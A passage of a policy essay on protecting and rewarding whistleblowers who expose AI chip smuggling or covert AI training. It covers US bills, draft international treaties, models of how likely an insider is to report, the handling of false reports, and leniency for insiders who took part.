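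The other bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced models until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight of AI.

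### Protection without payment

None of the laws in California, New York and the EU appears to pay whistleblowers. They do protect them from retaliation, but with gaps.

SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger only if it could become a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A technician who noticed an undeclared cluster of chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. New York's general law is broader than most because it doesn't require a legal violation. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have the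 same protections as other whistleblowers.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who reported a secret training run that broke no law, if she had good reason to think it was dangerous.

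A whistleblower could go to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress or a manager at her company. If the company fired her, she could complain to the Labor Department and take the case to a federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs.

The bill contains no reward. If the engineer earns $500,000 a year and retaliation keeps her out of work for two years, she could recover $2 million plus interest, which is $1 million more than the pay she lost. But if her employer did not retaliate, she would get nothing, however valuable her report was.

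Back pay may also be a small part of what AI staff stand to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bill would prevent employers from using contracts to remove its protections. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wants it also to forbid employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports.

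Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section on whistleblower protections.

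### Who would know that a country was cheating?

If governments one day agree to limit AI training by treaty, a government that broke the treaty could put far more effort into secrecy than a company could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification that rival countries could use to check on each other. Three use chips or monitoring devices, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying by national intelligence agencies.

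Different breaches would have different witnesses.

| Breach | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| A developer declares a training run but lies about the model or its safety tests | Researchers and engineers on the project, and the managers or officials who ordered the lie |
| A known data centre runs training that nobody has declared | The same people, plus staff who manage the computers |
| A government trains a model in a hidden data centre | The same people, plus builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip and power suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

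Running a hidden data centre is the hardest breach to see from outside, but it also involves the most potential witnesses. Splitting the training among several small sites would make it harder to spot by satellite, but would require more buildings and probably more staff who could report it.

A government that tried to cheat the monitoring would also create more witnesses. A hardware manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design needs several layers of approval, so many people at a chip factory would normally know about it. The government might also need specialists in attacking hardware. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors could perhaps approach most of the leading ones.

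### How could an engineer talk to an inspector?

Encrypting a message does not protect an engineer whose government has tampered with her computer or put a camera above her desk. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the treaty oblige the government to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps near the developer's offices. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower did not stand out.

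The visits might give engineers a routine reason to be near someone who can act on a report, as calling at an American port does for sailors.

A government could try to keep its most important engineers away or send impostors. Inspectors could check the visitors against published research and social media profiles, and ask them questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. The impostors could also reveal the deception. Sending every employee would be impractical at a company such as TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, so most visits would involve the staff with the most relevant knowledge.

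An honest engineer may not realise that her employer is cheating. Suppose her team used 5,000 chips in March, but the government declared only 2,000. She would notice the lie only if she saw the declaration. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the parts of the declaration that cover their own work.

Their simplest version uses an ordinary computer in a room with a representative from each side. The government loads it with information such as training code and records of how many chips each project used. The engineer reads the parts she knows about, while both representatives sit where they cannot see her screen or keyboard. The inspectors also take a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the files, to check that the government showed her the same declaration it gave them.

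Governments would not accept such visits if inspectors could use them to steal technology, so the two sides would agree on what employees may reveal. Employees could describe a suspected violation and explain where to look, but they could not simply hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also agree on the inspectors' questions, so the government could ask its staff afterward whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. A government that was cheating could use those conversations to frighten its staff.

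Baker and colleagues list financial rewards and asylum as possible incentives, along with staff training and public statements that reporting is legitimate. They do not suggest how large the rewards should be. They doubt that any of these incentives would overcome a major effort to select loyal staff and limit what each person knows.

### The whistleblower article in a draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They recommend guaranteed asylum, interviews in neutral places, and reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

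They also expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would be. That caution seems better justified. Whistleblower programmes have a long record in domestic law, but no arms treaty has relied on citizens to expose their own governments.

A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the computation used to train a leading model of 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

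With limits this low, a violation could be small. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. At $2 per chip an hour, the rate Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the computing time would cost about $1.4 million.

Article X of the draft protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments could not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison these people, cancel their visas or restrict their movements. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to their reports. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty.

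The draft also requires member countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and arrange a safe journey. Scher and colleagues included these duties because they saw that the nuclear treaties do not protect informants from their own governments, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency accepts information about secret nuclear work.

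They justify the article by arguing that intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside places such as military bases, while the people working there may themselves fear superintelligent AI. Some AI staff do fear it. A Google DeepMind engineer who publicly supported the Sanders bill said the most likely outcome of current development was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". But a government could easily keep people who say such things off a secret project.

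The draft is ambivalent about paying whistleblowers. Article X promises "incentives" but doesn't mention money. The notes on research restrictions suggest financial incentives, but the notes on Article X warn that people may see these as paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

#### Two problems for a Chinese or American whistleblower

The treaty would create a technical body to receive reports and protect the identities of the people who send them. But Article X requires this body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered.

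Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese data centre. China would apparently be entitled to see the report, since the article has no exception for reports about the country receiving them. The contents might identify her even without her name. An American who reported an American project would face the same danger.

The second problem is that inspections would need the unanimous approval of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Under this wording, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still investigate with its own intelligence agencies, but if a reward depended on an official inspection, the accused country could also block the payment.

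#### Is asylum realistic?

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, for intelligence or national security reasons. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

The number of whistleblowers seeking asylum would not be an obstacle, since even a large AI project has only a few hundred researchers and a single good witness could be enough to expose it. The 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make clear that AI whistleblowers qualify as refugees.

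Leaving the country would be much harder. A government that has hidden a data centre could confiscate the staff's passports or keep their families at home. Doing so would break the treaty, but that may not deter a government that is already breaking it. Asylum is more useful to staff who are already abroad, for example at a conference, or whose jobs let them travel.

### How likely is it that someone would report?

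Suppose that a secret project has n people who know about the violation, and that each has a chance q of reporting it before the project ends. The chance that a particular person keeps quiet is 1 − q. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Published lists of contributors give a rough idea of n. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. Scher and colleagues give 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Nobody knows q, so the table includes three possible values.

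| Project | People | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team the size of GPT-5's | 470 | 38% | 91% | 99% |
| Team the size of GPT-4's | 287 | 25% | 76% | 94% |
| Team the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 199 | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| Small secret team | 20 | 2% | 9.5% | 18% |

A team as large as GPT-4's would probably produce a report even if each member had only a 0.5 per cent chance of making one. For the team of 20 to be equally likely to produce a report, each member's chance would have to be 6.9 per cent.

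A government could probably manage with fewer people than these lists suggest. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. With 150 people and a q of 0.5 per cent, the chance of a report is 53 per cent.

#### Why the formula is too optimistic

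People on a secret project do not decide independently whether to report it, because they have passed the same security checks, work under the same guards and hear the same threats. If a government selects its staff well, all of them may be unlikely to talk.

Suppose vetting has an even chance of working perfectly, in which case nobody would report. If it fails, each of 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. The average person's chance is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 76 to 47 per cent. Adding staff could not raise it above 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that nobody would report.

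Compartmentalizing the work, so that each person knows only what she needs to, reduces n. Most of the 287 might believe they were working on a lawful, declared model. If only 30 knew the truth, the chance of a report would be 14 per cent. Letting employees check declarations is meant to overcome this, because someone who doesn't know about the violation may still spot a false number in one.

A report also has to reach someone who believes it. If only half of reports did, the 76 per cent would fall to 51 per cent.

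But the lists of contributors leave out most of the people who build and supply a data centre. Suppose a hidden site needs 200 such workers, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it. Adding them to the team of 20 researchers raises the chance of at least one report from 9.5 per cent to 26 per cent.

#### What happens when AI does the research?

AI already writes most of the code at leading developers and does a growing share of their research. If it continues to replace engineers, a covert project could need far fewer people. Cutting a team from 287 to 60 would reduce the chance of a report from 76 per cent to 26 per cent, even if the remaining staff were no more loyal. The chance would probably fall further, because the government could keep the people it trusted most.

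Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as senior managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. A reward programme for covert training may therefore increasingly have to target electricians and suppliers. These workers could identify a hidden building full of chips, but they might not know what the chips were computing. Their report would be enough to show a violation of MIRI's draft, which bans unmonitored clusters as well as large training runs, but not of a treaty that restricted only the training.

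Baker and colleagues also mention that AI systems could act as whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train their AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove this behaviour, but that person would be another human who might report the violation.

### Who would pay if nobody paid a fine?

Even when a company is to blame, a percentage reward may be too small. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million. A 30 per cent reward would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. Under the Sanders bill, the company might have to dissolve and its managers might go to prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Neither penalty produces money for a reward.

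A government that cheated on a treaty would be even less likely to pay. MIRI's draft treaty lets the Executive Council order extra monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions, but it lists no fines. Member countries would have to punish companies and researchers at home for forbidden research, but a government is unlikely to fine its own secret project.

The money would therefore have to come from elsewhere. Member countries could pay into a standing fund in advance. A treaty could also adapt Leo Szilard's idea of charging the accused government. Each country would leave a deposit with a neutral bank and lose part of it if inspectors confirmed a violation.

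A fund could adjust each payment to the whistleblower's situation and cover relocation, schooling and security for her family. But if a committee decided each award, the amounts would be hard to predict, and the fund's contributors could use their influence to block an award that was embarrassing.

A flat bounty would be more predictable. For example, the treaty could promise $3 million to anyone who reported the location of an undeclared data centre. But the same amount would have to suit both a security guard and a chief scientist, and a large guaranteed sum could tempt people to stage a violation. A standing fund that paid published bounties, with extra help for people who had to flee, would have most of the advantages of both approaches.

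A reward need not be enormous to cover a whistleblower's expected losses. An AI engineer at a private company who has a 40 per cent chance of losing $2 million in shares and $1.5 million in earnings faces an expected loss of $1.4 million. If she has a 50 per cent chance of being paid after two years, a bounty of about $3.3 million would cover it. By comparison, the computing time for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip per hour.

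### Can money compete with state surveillance?

An engineer at a secret government laboratory has much more to lose than shares. Suppose she regards a long prison sentence and the danger to her family as equivalent to losing $50 million. If she has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, her expected loss is $25 million. If she also has only a 50 per cent chance of being paid, the bounty would have to be $50 million to offset that loss, even if the money arrived immediately. If a safer reporting channel reduced her chance of being caught to 5 per cent, a $5 million bounty would be enough.

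On these assumptions, a safe way to report is worth more than any bounty a treaty is likely to offer. Many people would refuse to risk their families' safety for any amount of money. An unexplained payment could also expose a whistleblower, and she may be unable to spend it unless she leaves the country. Offering rewards could even help the government portray every whistleblower as a paid foreign agent.

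There is still an argument for paying whistleblowers. If a government keeps everyone who fears superintelligent AI off the project, the remaining staff may have little moral reason to report it. A large reward and a new life abroad might be the only things that could tempt them. A whistleblower who gives up her home and profession also needs an income, whatever her motives.

Rewards seem most promising for people with a minor role in the project, such as a foreign cooling engineer or a clerk at a power equipment supplier. They face less surveillance, can often travel and may accept a smaller reward. If a reward raised the chance of reporting from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent for each of 200 such workers, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18 to 63 per cent. But no study shows that a reward could have such a large effect. If each worker's chance rose by only 6.9 per cent in relative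 terms, as the number of False Claims Act suits did after courts made them more profitable, the chance of at least one report would rise only to 19 per cent.

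## How many reports would be false, and what keeps them out?

A false report is a report of a violation that did not happen. An engineer who reports a secret data centre, for example, may be mistaken or lying, and investigators could waste months on her claim. Nobody knows what share of reports about chips would be false, partly because the agencies that already pay rewards publish very little about the tips they reject. Most of the tips they receive seem to lead nowhere, though there are few documented cases of lying.

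### Why people would send false reports

Honest mistakes would probably be common. A warehouse worker who sees a crate of H200s addressed to Shenzhen may report a licensed shipment as smuggling, because few companies show their export licences to warehouse staff.

Others would guess. Someone who has read about Megaspeed could accuse a dozen other Singaporean cloud companies and hope that one of them is guilty. If a guess takes an hour's work and has a one in 1,000 chance of earning $5 million, that hour is worth $5,000 on average.

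Former employees and business rivals may want to make false reports even without a reward. For example, a distributor that loses a contract could accuse the winner of smuggling, hoping that the server maker will hold the winner's next shipment.

Governments could send false reports too. A Chinese agency trying to protect a smuggling route could send BIS's few investigators after honest companies elsewhere. Under a treaty limiting AI training, a government could invent a secret data centre on a rival's military base and demand an inspection.

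### How many tips lead anywhere

About 15 per cent of the tips the SEC receives lead to some form of investigation, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *When Whistleblowers Get Rewards* (2018). The centre, which campaigns for rewards, counted 28,100 tips and 59 award recipients between 2011 and 2018, or one recipient for every 476 tips. That ratio understates how many tips were sound, because awards often come years after the tip and a true report earns no award if the sanctions are too small.

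A more recent figure is hard to find. The law professor Alexander Platt complains in *Going Dark(er)* (2023) that the SEC does not disclose how often its staff refer tips for further investigation. In 2021 the agency said it was tracking more than 1,300 matters in which a tip had opened an inquiry or gone to staff on an existing case. It left this number out of its 2022 report without explanation. The 2021 figure does not give a success rate, because it counts matters open at the time, whatever year the tips arrived.

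A few people can account for a large share of the tips. The same two people sent the SEC about 7,000 tips in the 2023 financial year, 14,000 in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*. Everyone else together sent about 11,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Staff can presumably recognise the two senders and deal with similar tips in batches, which may reduce the burden, but they still have to check whether any of the tips are useful.

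The SEC can permanently bar people from its programme, but only for making three or more frivolous claims for awards, such as asking for a share of a fine that had nothing to do with their tip. It barred five people in 2025. Someone who sends thousands of useless tips but never claims an award could not be barred under this rule.

Proven lies seem rare. The law firm Perkins Coie mentions an early case in which the SEC refused an award because the claimant had routinely lied to its staff. But agencies have little reason to publicise such cases, and most liars probably never get far enough to claim an award.

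#### What a declined lawsuit means

The Justice Department joins nearly 25 per cent of the suits that whistleblowers bring under the False Claims Act, according to the National Whistleblower Center. The rest are not necessarily false. Officials may believe a whistleblower but decline to join because they think too little money is at stake, because they doubt they could prove the company knew its claims were false, or because her own lawyers can handle the case. The largest judgment ever in a suit the government did not join, now before the Third Circuit, came after a jury believed the whistleblower.

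Most declined suits fail, but a company can win in court even when the report is true, because the evidence is thin or the law is unclear. We can therefore infer very little from the 25 per cent figure about how many whistleblowers were wrong, and even less about how many lied.

### Reports written by AI

Software projects have already had trouble with machine-written reports. Many of them pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws, much as an agency with a reward programme pays whistleblowers.

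One of the best-known cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying bounties for reports of security flaws. It had just received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a flaw, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. He had also tried banning the senders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

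In April the project said that it was receiving security reports at about twice the 2025 rate, even though it no longer paid for them, but that worthless ones had stopped being a problem. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15 to 16 per cent of the reports now identified a real security flaw, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs.

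Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. But AI models were also getting much better at finding flaws, and the curl figures cannot separate the two effects. They do show that stopping payment does not necessarily reduce the number of reports, and that AI-written reports can be good.

BIS would find such reports harder to handle, because a programmer can often test a claimed flaw by running the software, but an official in Washington cannot look inside a warehouse in Malaysia. AI would help an honest clerk there write a clear report in English, but it would also help a speculator send 1,000 detailed and plausible accusations. Clumsy writing would no longer help BIS much in spotting worthless reports.

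There is no good public evidence yet that AI has burdened government tip lines. The SEC's 2025 report does not mention machine-written tips or explain how two people sent so many tips.

### How rewards could make an office catch fewer smugglers

Suppose BIS receives 10,000 reports a year and 1 per cent of them are true. Its staff screen the reports and pass on 90 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. Investigators would then receive 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so about 15 per cent of the reports they investigated would be sound. (The SEC's 15 per cent is something else: the share of all tips that staff investigate.)

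Now suppose rewards double the number of true reports and triple the number of false ones, and the office can investigate only 300 reports a year.

| | Without rewards | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 100 | 200 |
| False reports | 9,900 | 29,700 |
| True reports that pass screening | 90 | 180 |
| False reports that pass screening | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of investigated reports that are sound | 15% | 11% |
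| Violations found in 300 investigations | 46 | 32 |

The office would catch fewer smugglers even though twice as many people had sent it true reports. With enough investigators, it could follow up every report that passed screening and find 180 violations instead of 90, but it would have to run 1,665 investigations instead of 585.

The result holds only if false reports grow faster than true ones. If both doubled, 15 per cent of the investigated reports would still be sound and the office would still find 46 violations. When court rulings made False Claims Act suits more profitable, the extra suits seemed to be no worse than the rest. But those whistleblowers had to bring a lawsuit, and speculative tips to BIS could grow much faster.

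These numbers are invented. The harm would be smaller if a larger share of the reports were true to begin with. If that share started at 10 per cent, the same growth in reports would reduce the violations found from 200 to 171.

Slightly better screening would also solve the problem. In the original example, the office would be back to 46 violations if staff let through 3.3 per cent of the false reports instead of 5 per cent.

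### Why larger rewards need better courts

Another approach is to make lying unprofitable. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model a company that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it does. The employee can report the company, truthfully or falsely, or keep quiet. If she reports, she receives a reward R when the court convicts the company and pays a penalty f when it does not.

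The court makes mistakes. It convicts a guilty company with probability g and an innocent one with probability w. Leaving retaliation aside, the employee's choices are simple:

- A true report pays if g × R > (1 − g) × f.
- A false report pays if w × R > (1 − w) × f.

A good programme makes the first statement true and the second false. Suppose the reward is $10 million, and the court convicts 80 per cent of guilty companies and 10 per cent of innocent ones.

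| Penalty if the case fails | Expected gain from a true report | Expected gain from a false report | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $7.9 million | $550,000 | Reports even an innocent company |
| $10 million | $6 million | −$8 million | Reports only a guilty company |
| $50 million | −$2 million | −$44 million | Never reports |

In this example, any penalty between about $1.1 million and $40 million would work. Larger rewards require a larger minimum penalty to deter lies. If the reward rose to $20 million, that minimum would double to $2.2 million.

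A more accurate court makes the programme much easier to design. If the court convicted only 60 per cent of guilty companies and as many as 40 per cent of innocent ones, the penalty would have to be between $6.7 million and $15 million. Demanding stronger evidence does not always help, because the court would then convict fewer guilty companies as well as fewer innocent ones, and honest employees might stop reporting. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only change that always helps.

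False reports also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to be accused anyway gains less from obeying the law. With a $50 million fine and the more accurate court, a company whose employee reports only real violations breaks the law if it would gain more than $40 million. If she reports it whether or not it broke the law, that threshold falls to $35 million.

If retaliation would cost the employee P, a reward of f + 2P, where f is the penalty for a false report, is enough to make her report only guilty companies. The sales manager in the earlier example had an expected loss of $600,000, so the formula pairs a $10 million reward with an $8.8 million penalty. Few people could pay that, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for lying. They also warn against introducing rewards in countries with inaccurate courts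 and weak protection for whistleblowers.

The model leaves out honest mistakes, because it assumes the employee always knows whether the company is guilty. It also assumes every report goes to court, whereas BIS would reject most bad ones much earlier, so the real chance of being paid for a lie should be far lower than 10 per cent. In the simple version, an honest employee pays the penalty whenever a guilty company is acquitted. A later version adds a separate trial to decide whether she lied, and the main conclusions still hold.

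The model is still useful for thinking about foreign and anonymous whistleblowers. American prosecutors could rarely punish a liar in Shenzhen or one they could not identify, so f would be close to zero. BIS would then have to rely almost entirely on checking the facts.

### What one believed lie can cost

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks, and they passed his account to the Americans, who knew him by the code name "Curveball". In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, presented the story to the United Nations Security Council. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks later and found no such laboratories. In 2011 Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

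The United States might have invaded without his story, but his story was among the main pieces of evidence that Iraq had biological weapons. German officials had not let the CIA interview him before the war. American analysts had satellite pictures of a wall that would have stopped trucks from entering one site the way he described. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysts had explained this away by guessing that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

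Janabi's case is extreme, but a treaty on AI training could face the same danger. MIRI's draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum, which is what Janabi wanted. An engineer who wanted to leave China could invent a secret training run and describe it convincingly, because she would know how real ones work. The Iraqi case also shows that physical checks are of little use if officials explain away any result they don't like.

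### Which safeguards would work for chips?

#### Sworn statements

Only the U.S. Senate text of the chip bill requires whistleblowers to swear to their information to receive an award. This difference matters less because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Both that text and the House Rules Committee version also deny protection from retaliation to anyone who knowingly reports false information.

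Requiring a sworn statement might deter speculators and angry former employees. It would not prevent honest mistakes, and it would hardly deter a foreign government's agent. It could also disqualify an honest insider from a reward if she told BIS about a shipment by telephone and swore to the details later, because her original information would not have been under oath. BIS could reduce that risk by putting the declaration on its online form and warning callers to use the form.

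#### Payment only after a fine

Under both texts, a whistleblower earns nothing until BIS has collected a fine. This is a strong defence against people who lie for money, because they would have to deceive investigators and perhaps a court. But it does not deter someone who sends a hundred guesses, since she loses nothing by sending them. It also does not deter a rival or a foreign government that only wants BIS to open an investigation.

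Some changes to the bill, such as paying a flat bounty when prosecutors file charges, would help honest insiders but weaken this defence. Paying for recovered servers would be safer, because agents would have the physical servers. But the bounty would have to be well below the price of a server, or someone could buy one and plant it.

#### Lawyers

Most lawyers who represent whistleblowers are paid only if their client wins an award, so they have good reason to turn away weak cases. The SEC received nearly 50 tips every working day in 2021 and had only a few dozen people to review them, according to the University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022). Platt argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022) that the agency has in effect left much of the screening to private lawyers. Up to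 2020, people with lawyers received twice as many SEC awards as people without them.

That does not prove that lawyers screen out false reports, because the SEC does not publish how many unsuccessful tips came through lawyers. Connections may also matter, since Platt found that about a quarter of the award money went to clients of lawyers who had worked for the SEC.

Lawyers select cases for profit as well as truth. A lawyer might well turn away a clerk with perfect evidence against a reseller that can pay only $2 million, so BIS should not treat the lack of a lawyer as a sign that a report is weak.

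#### Bans on repeat offenders

The chip bill would ban people who send "multiple" reports that are not credible. Unlike the SEC's rule, this ban would cover the reports themselves, so BIS could use it against someone who sent thousands of them. But both texts allow anonymous reports, so a banned person could send the next one without a name. She would have to identify herself to collect an award, which would at least discourage people motivated by money.

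The rule could also silence honest people. A report can fail to convince BIS because it lacks detail, and two reports might count as "multiple". Suppose a warehouse worker sends two vague reports about unusual crates, then photographs the serial numbers for a third report. If BIS has banned her by then, it could lose its best lead. It would be better to ban only people whose reports were knowingly false or plainly frivolous, and to let them appeal.

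#### Checking the chips

The most useful safeguard is probably a quick fact check. If a report includes the servers' serial numbers, BIS can ask the manufacturer for the buyer's name. Made-up numbers would fail this check at once. A rival could copy real ones, but BIS could then ask the buyer to show that it still had the machines.

Congress may make such checks easier through the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

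In the screening example, suppose BIS also checks the location or serial numbers in every report that passes the first screening, and this second check passes 90 per cent of the true reports and 10 per cent of the false ones. With rewards, 162 true reports and about 149 false ones would remain. An office able to investigate 300 would find about 157 violations, compared with 32 after the first screening alone. Without rewards, 81 true reports would pass both checks, and the office could investigate them all. Rewards would nearly double the number of violations found, whereas with only the first screening they reduced it.

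This calculation assumes that the second check catches different mistakes from the first, and that BIS can carry it out cheaply. Neither will always be true. Chips already in China may have no way to report their location, and smugglers would try to fake the location signal. A location check would also fail to detect illegal remote access, because the chips would be where the supplier said they were.

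To check a report of a covert training run, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that would record the chips' network traffic or power use. If an engineer reported a secret run at a monitored data centre, inspectors could compare her account with those records. But the technical checks still need a great deal of research before they could stop a determined government from evading them, and a hidden data centre would have no monitoring devices. For some time, inspectors may have to judge the most serious accusations mainly by questioning the whistleblower and visiting the site.

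## Should insiders who took part be paid, and what happens to the secrets they bring?

The people who know most about a smuggling scheme often helped to run it. The person who hired the broker and approved the false paperwork, for example, can explain the whole operation, unlike a warehouse worker who saw only a crate. A whistleblower who took part in the violation she reports is called a culpable insider. Paying her may expose a ring that nobody else would reveal, but it also rewards an offender.

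Besides evidence of a crime, an insider's files could include trade secrets, chip designs or an AI model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model.

### Why competition authorities bargain with offenders

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Under a leniency programme, a member that reports the cartel escapes some or all of its punishment.

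Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* explains why encouraging participants to report one another works against cartels and other organised crime. Offenders cannot enforce an illegal agreement in court, so they have to trust one another. Each also gains evidence against the others by working with them. A smuggling ring has the same weaknesses. A broker cheated by his partners cannot sue them, but he has their messages as evidence.

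Leniency can break up a cartel even if fines are too low to make the cartel unprofitable, because each member fears that another will report first. Spagnolo therefore wants to reserve the greatest benefit for the first to report. If every member could get the same deal at any time, they could all wait without risking a worse one.

In 1993 the US Justice Department made full immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel not yet under investigation, and extended it to staff who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to as many as three a month, and more than half came before an investigation had begun. Offenders clearly responded to the more generous and predictable offer. But the department changed several rules at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, and a rise in detected cartels does not prove that fewer exist.

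*The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) argues for paying individual employees as well. As in the sales manager's case, the company would then have to pay everyone who knew more to stay quiet. In the paper's model, these bounties work best alongside leniency for companies, because a company that confesses no longer has to pay for silence. Suppose a company would need a $6 million reward to betray its partners, and 12 long-serving employees know about the cartel. If the company can get full leniency, a bounty of just over $500,000 for an employee is enough to break the cartel, because keeping all 12 quiet would cost more than $6 million.

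BIS already reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own export violations. Rewards for staff could therefore push more companies to confess.

Some laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that leniency alone led participants to form fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When the experimenters added rewards, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell. Spagnolo, who worked on that experiment, describes an earlier one in which rewards did not increase deterrence. He suspects that its participants, who played only one round, did not fully understand the game.

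### The case against paying offenders

Many people would object that offenders don't deserve the money. A manager who earned bonuses from smuggling would profit again by ending it, while a colleague who refused to take part might know too little to earn a reward. Aubert and colleagues accept that the public may dislike large payments to the guilty. Secret payments would avoid the outcry, but insiders would then find it harder to trust the government to pay.

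Another objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when shielded from some of the consequences. A manager might join a smuggling ring more readily if she knew she could later report it, escape punishment and collect an award. But her partners could do the same, so she would have less reason to trust them and joining would be riskier. The cartel models suggest that this loss of trust usually outweighs the added temptation to join, but they assume members understand the programme and believe its promises.

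Opinions differ most about ringleaders. Aubert and colleagues would pay even the person who started the cartel. They argue that if people set up cartels in order to report them, companies would become extremely cautious about joining one. But they concede that denying leniency to ringleaders might discourage people from starting cartels. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, excluding ringleaders from leniency did not change deterrence, although prices rose.

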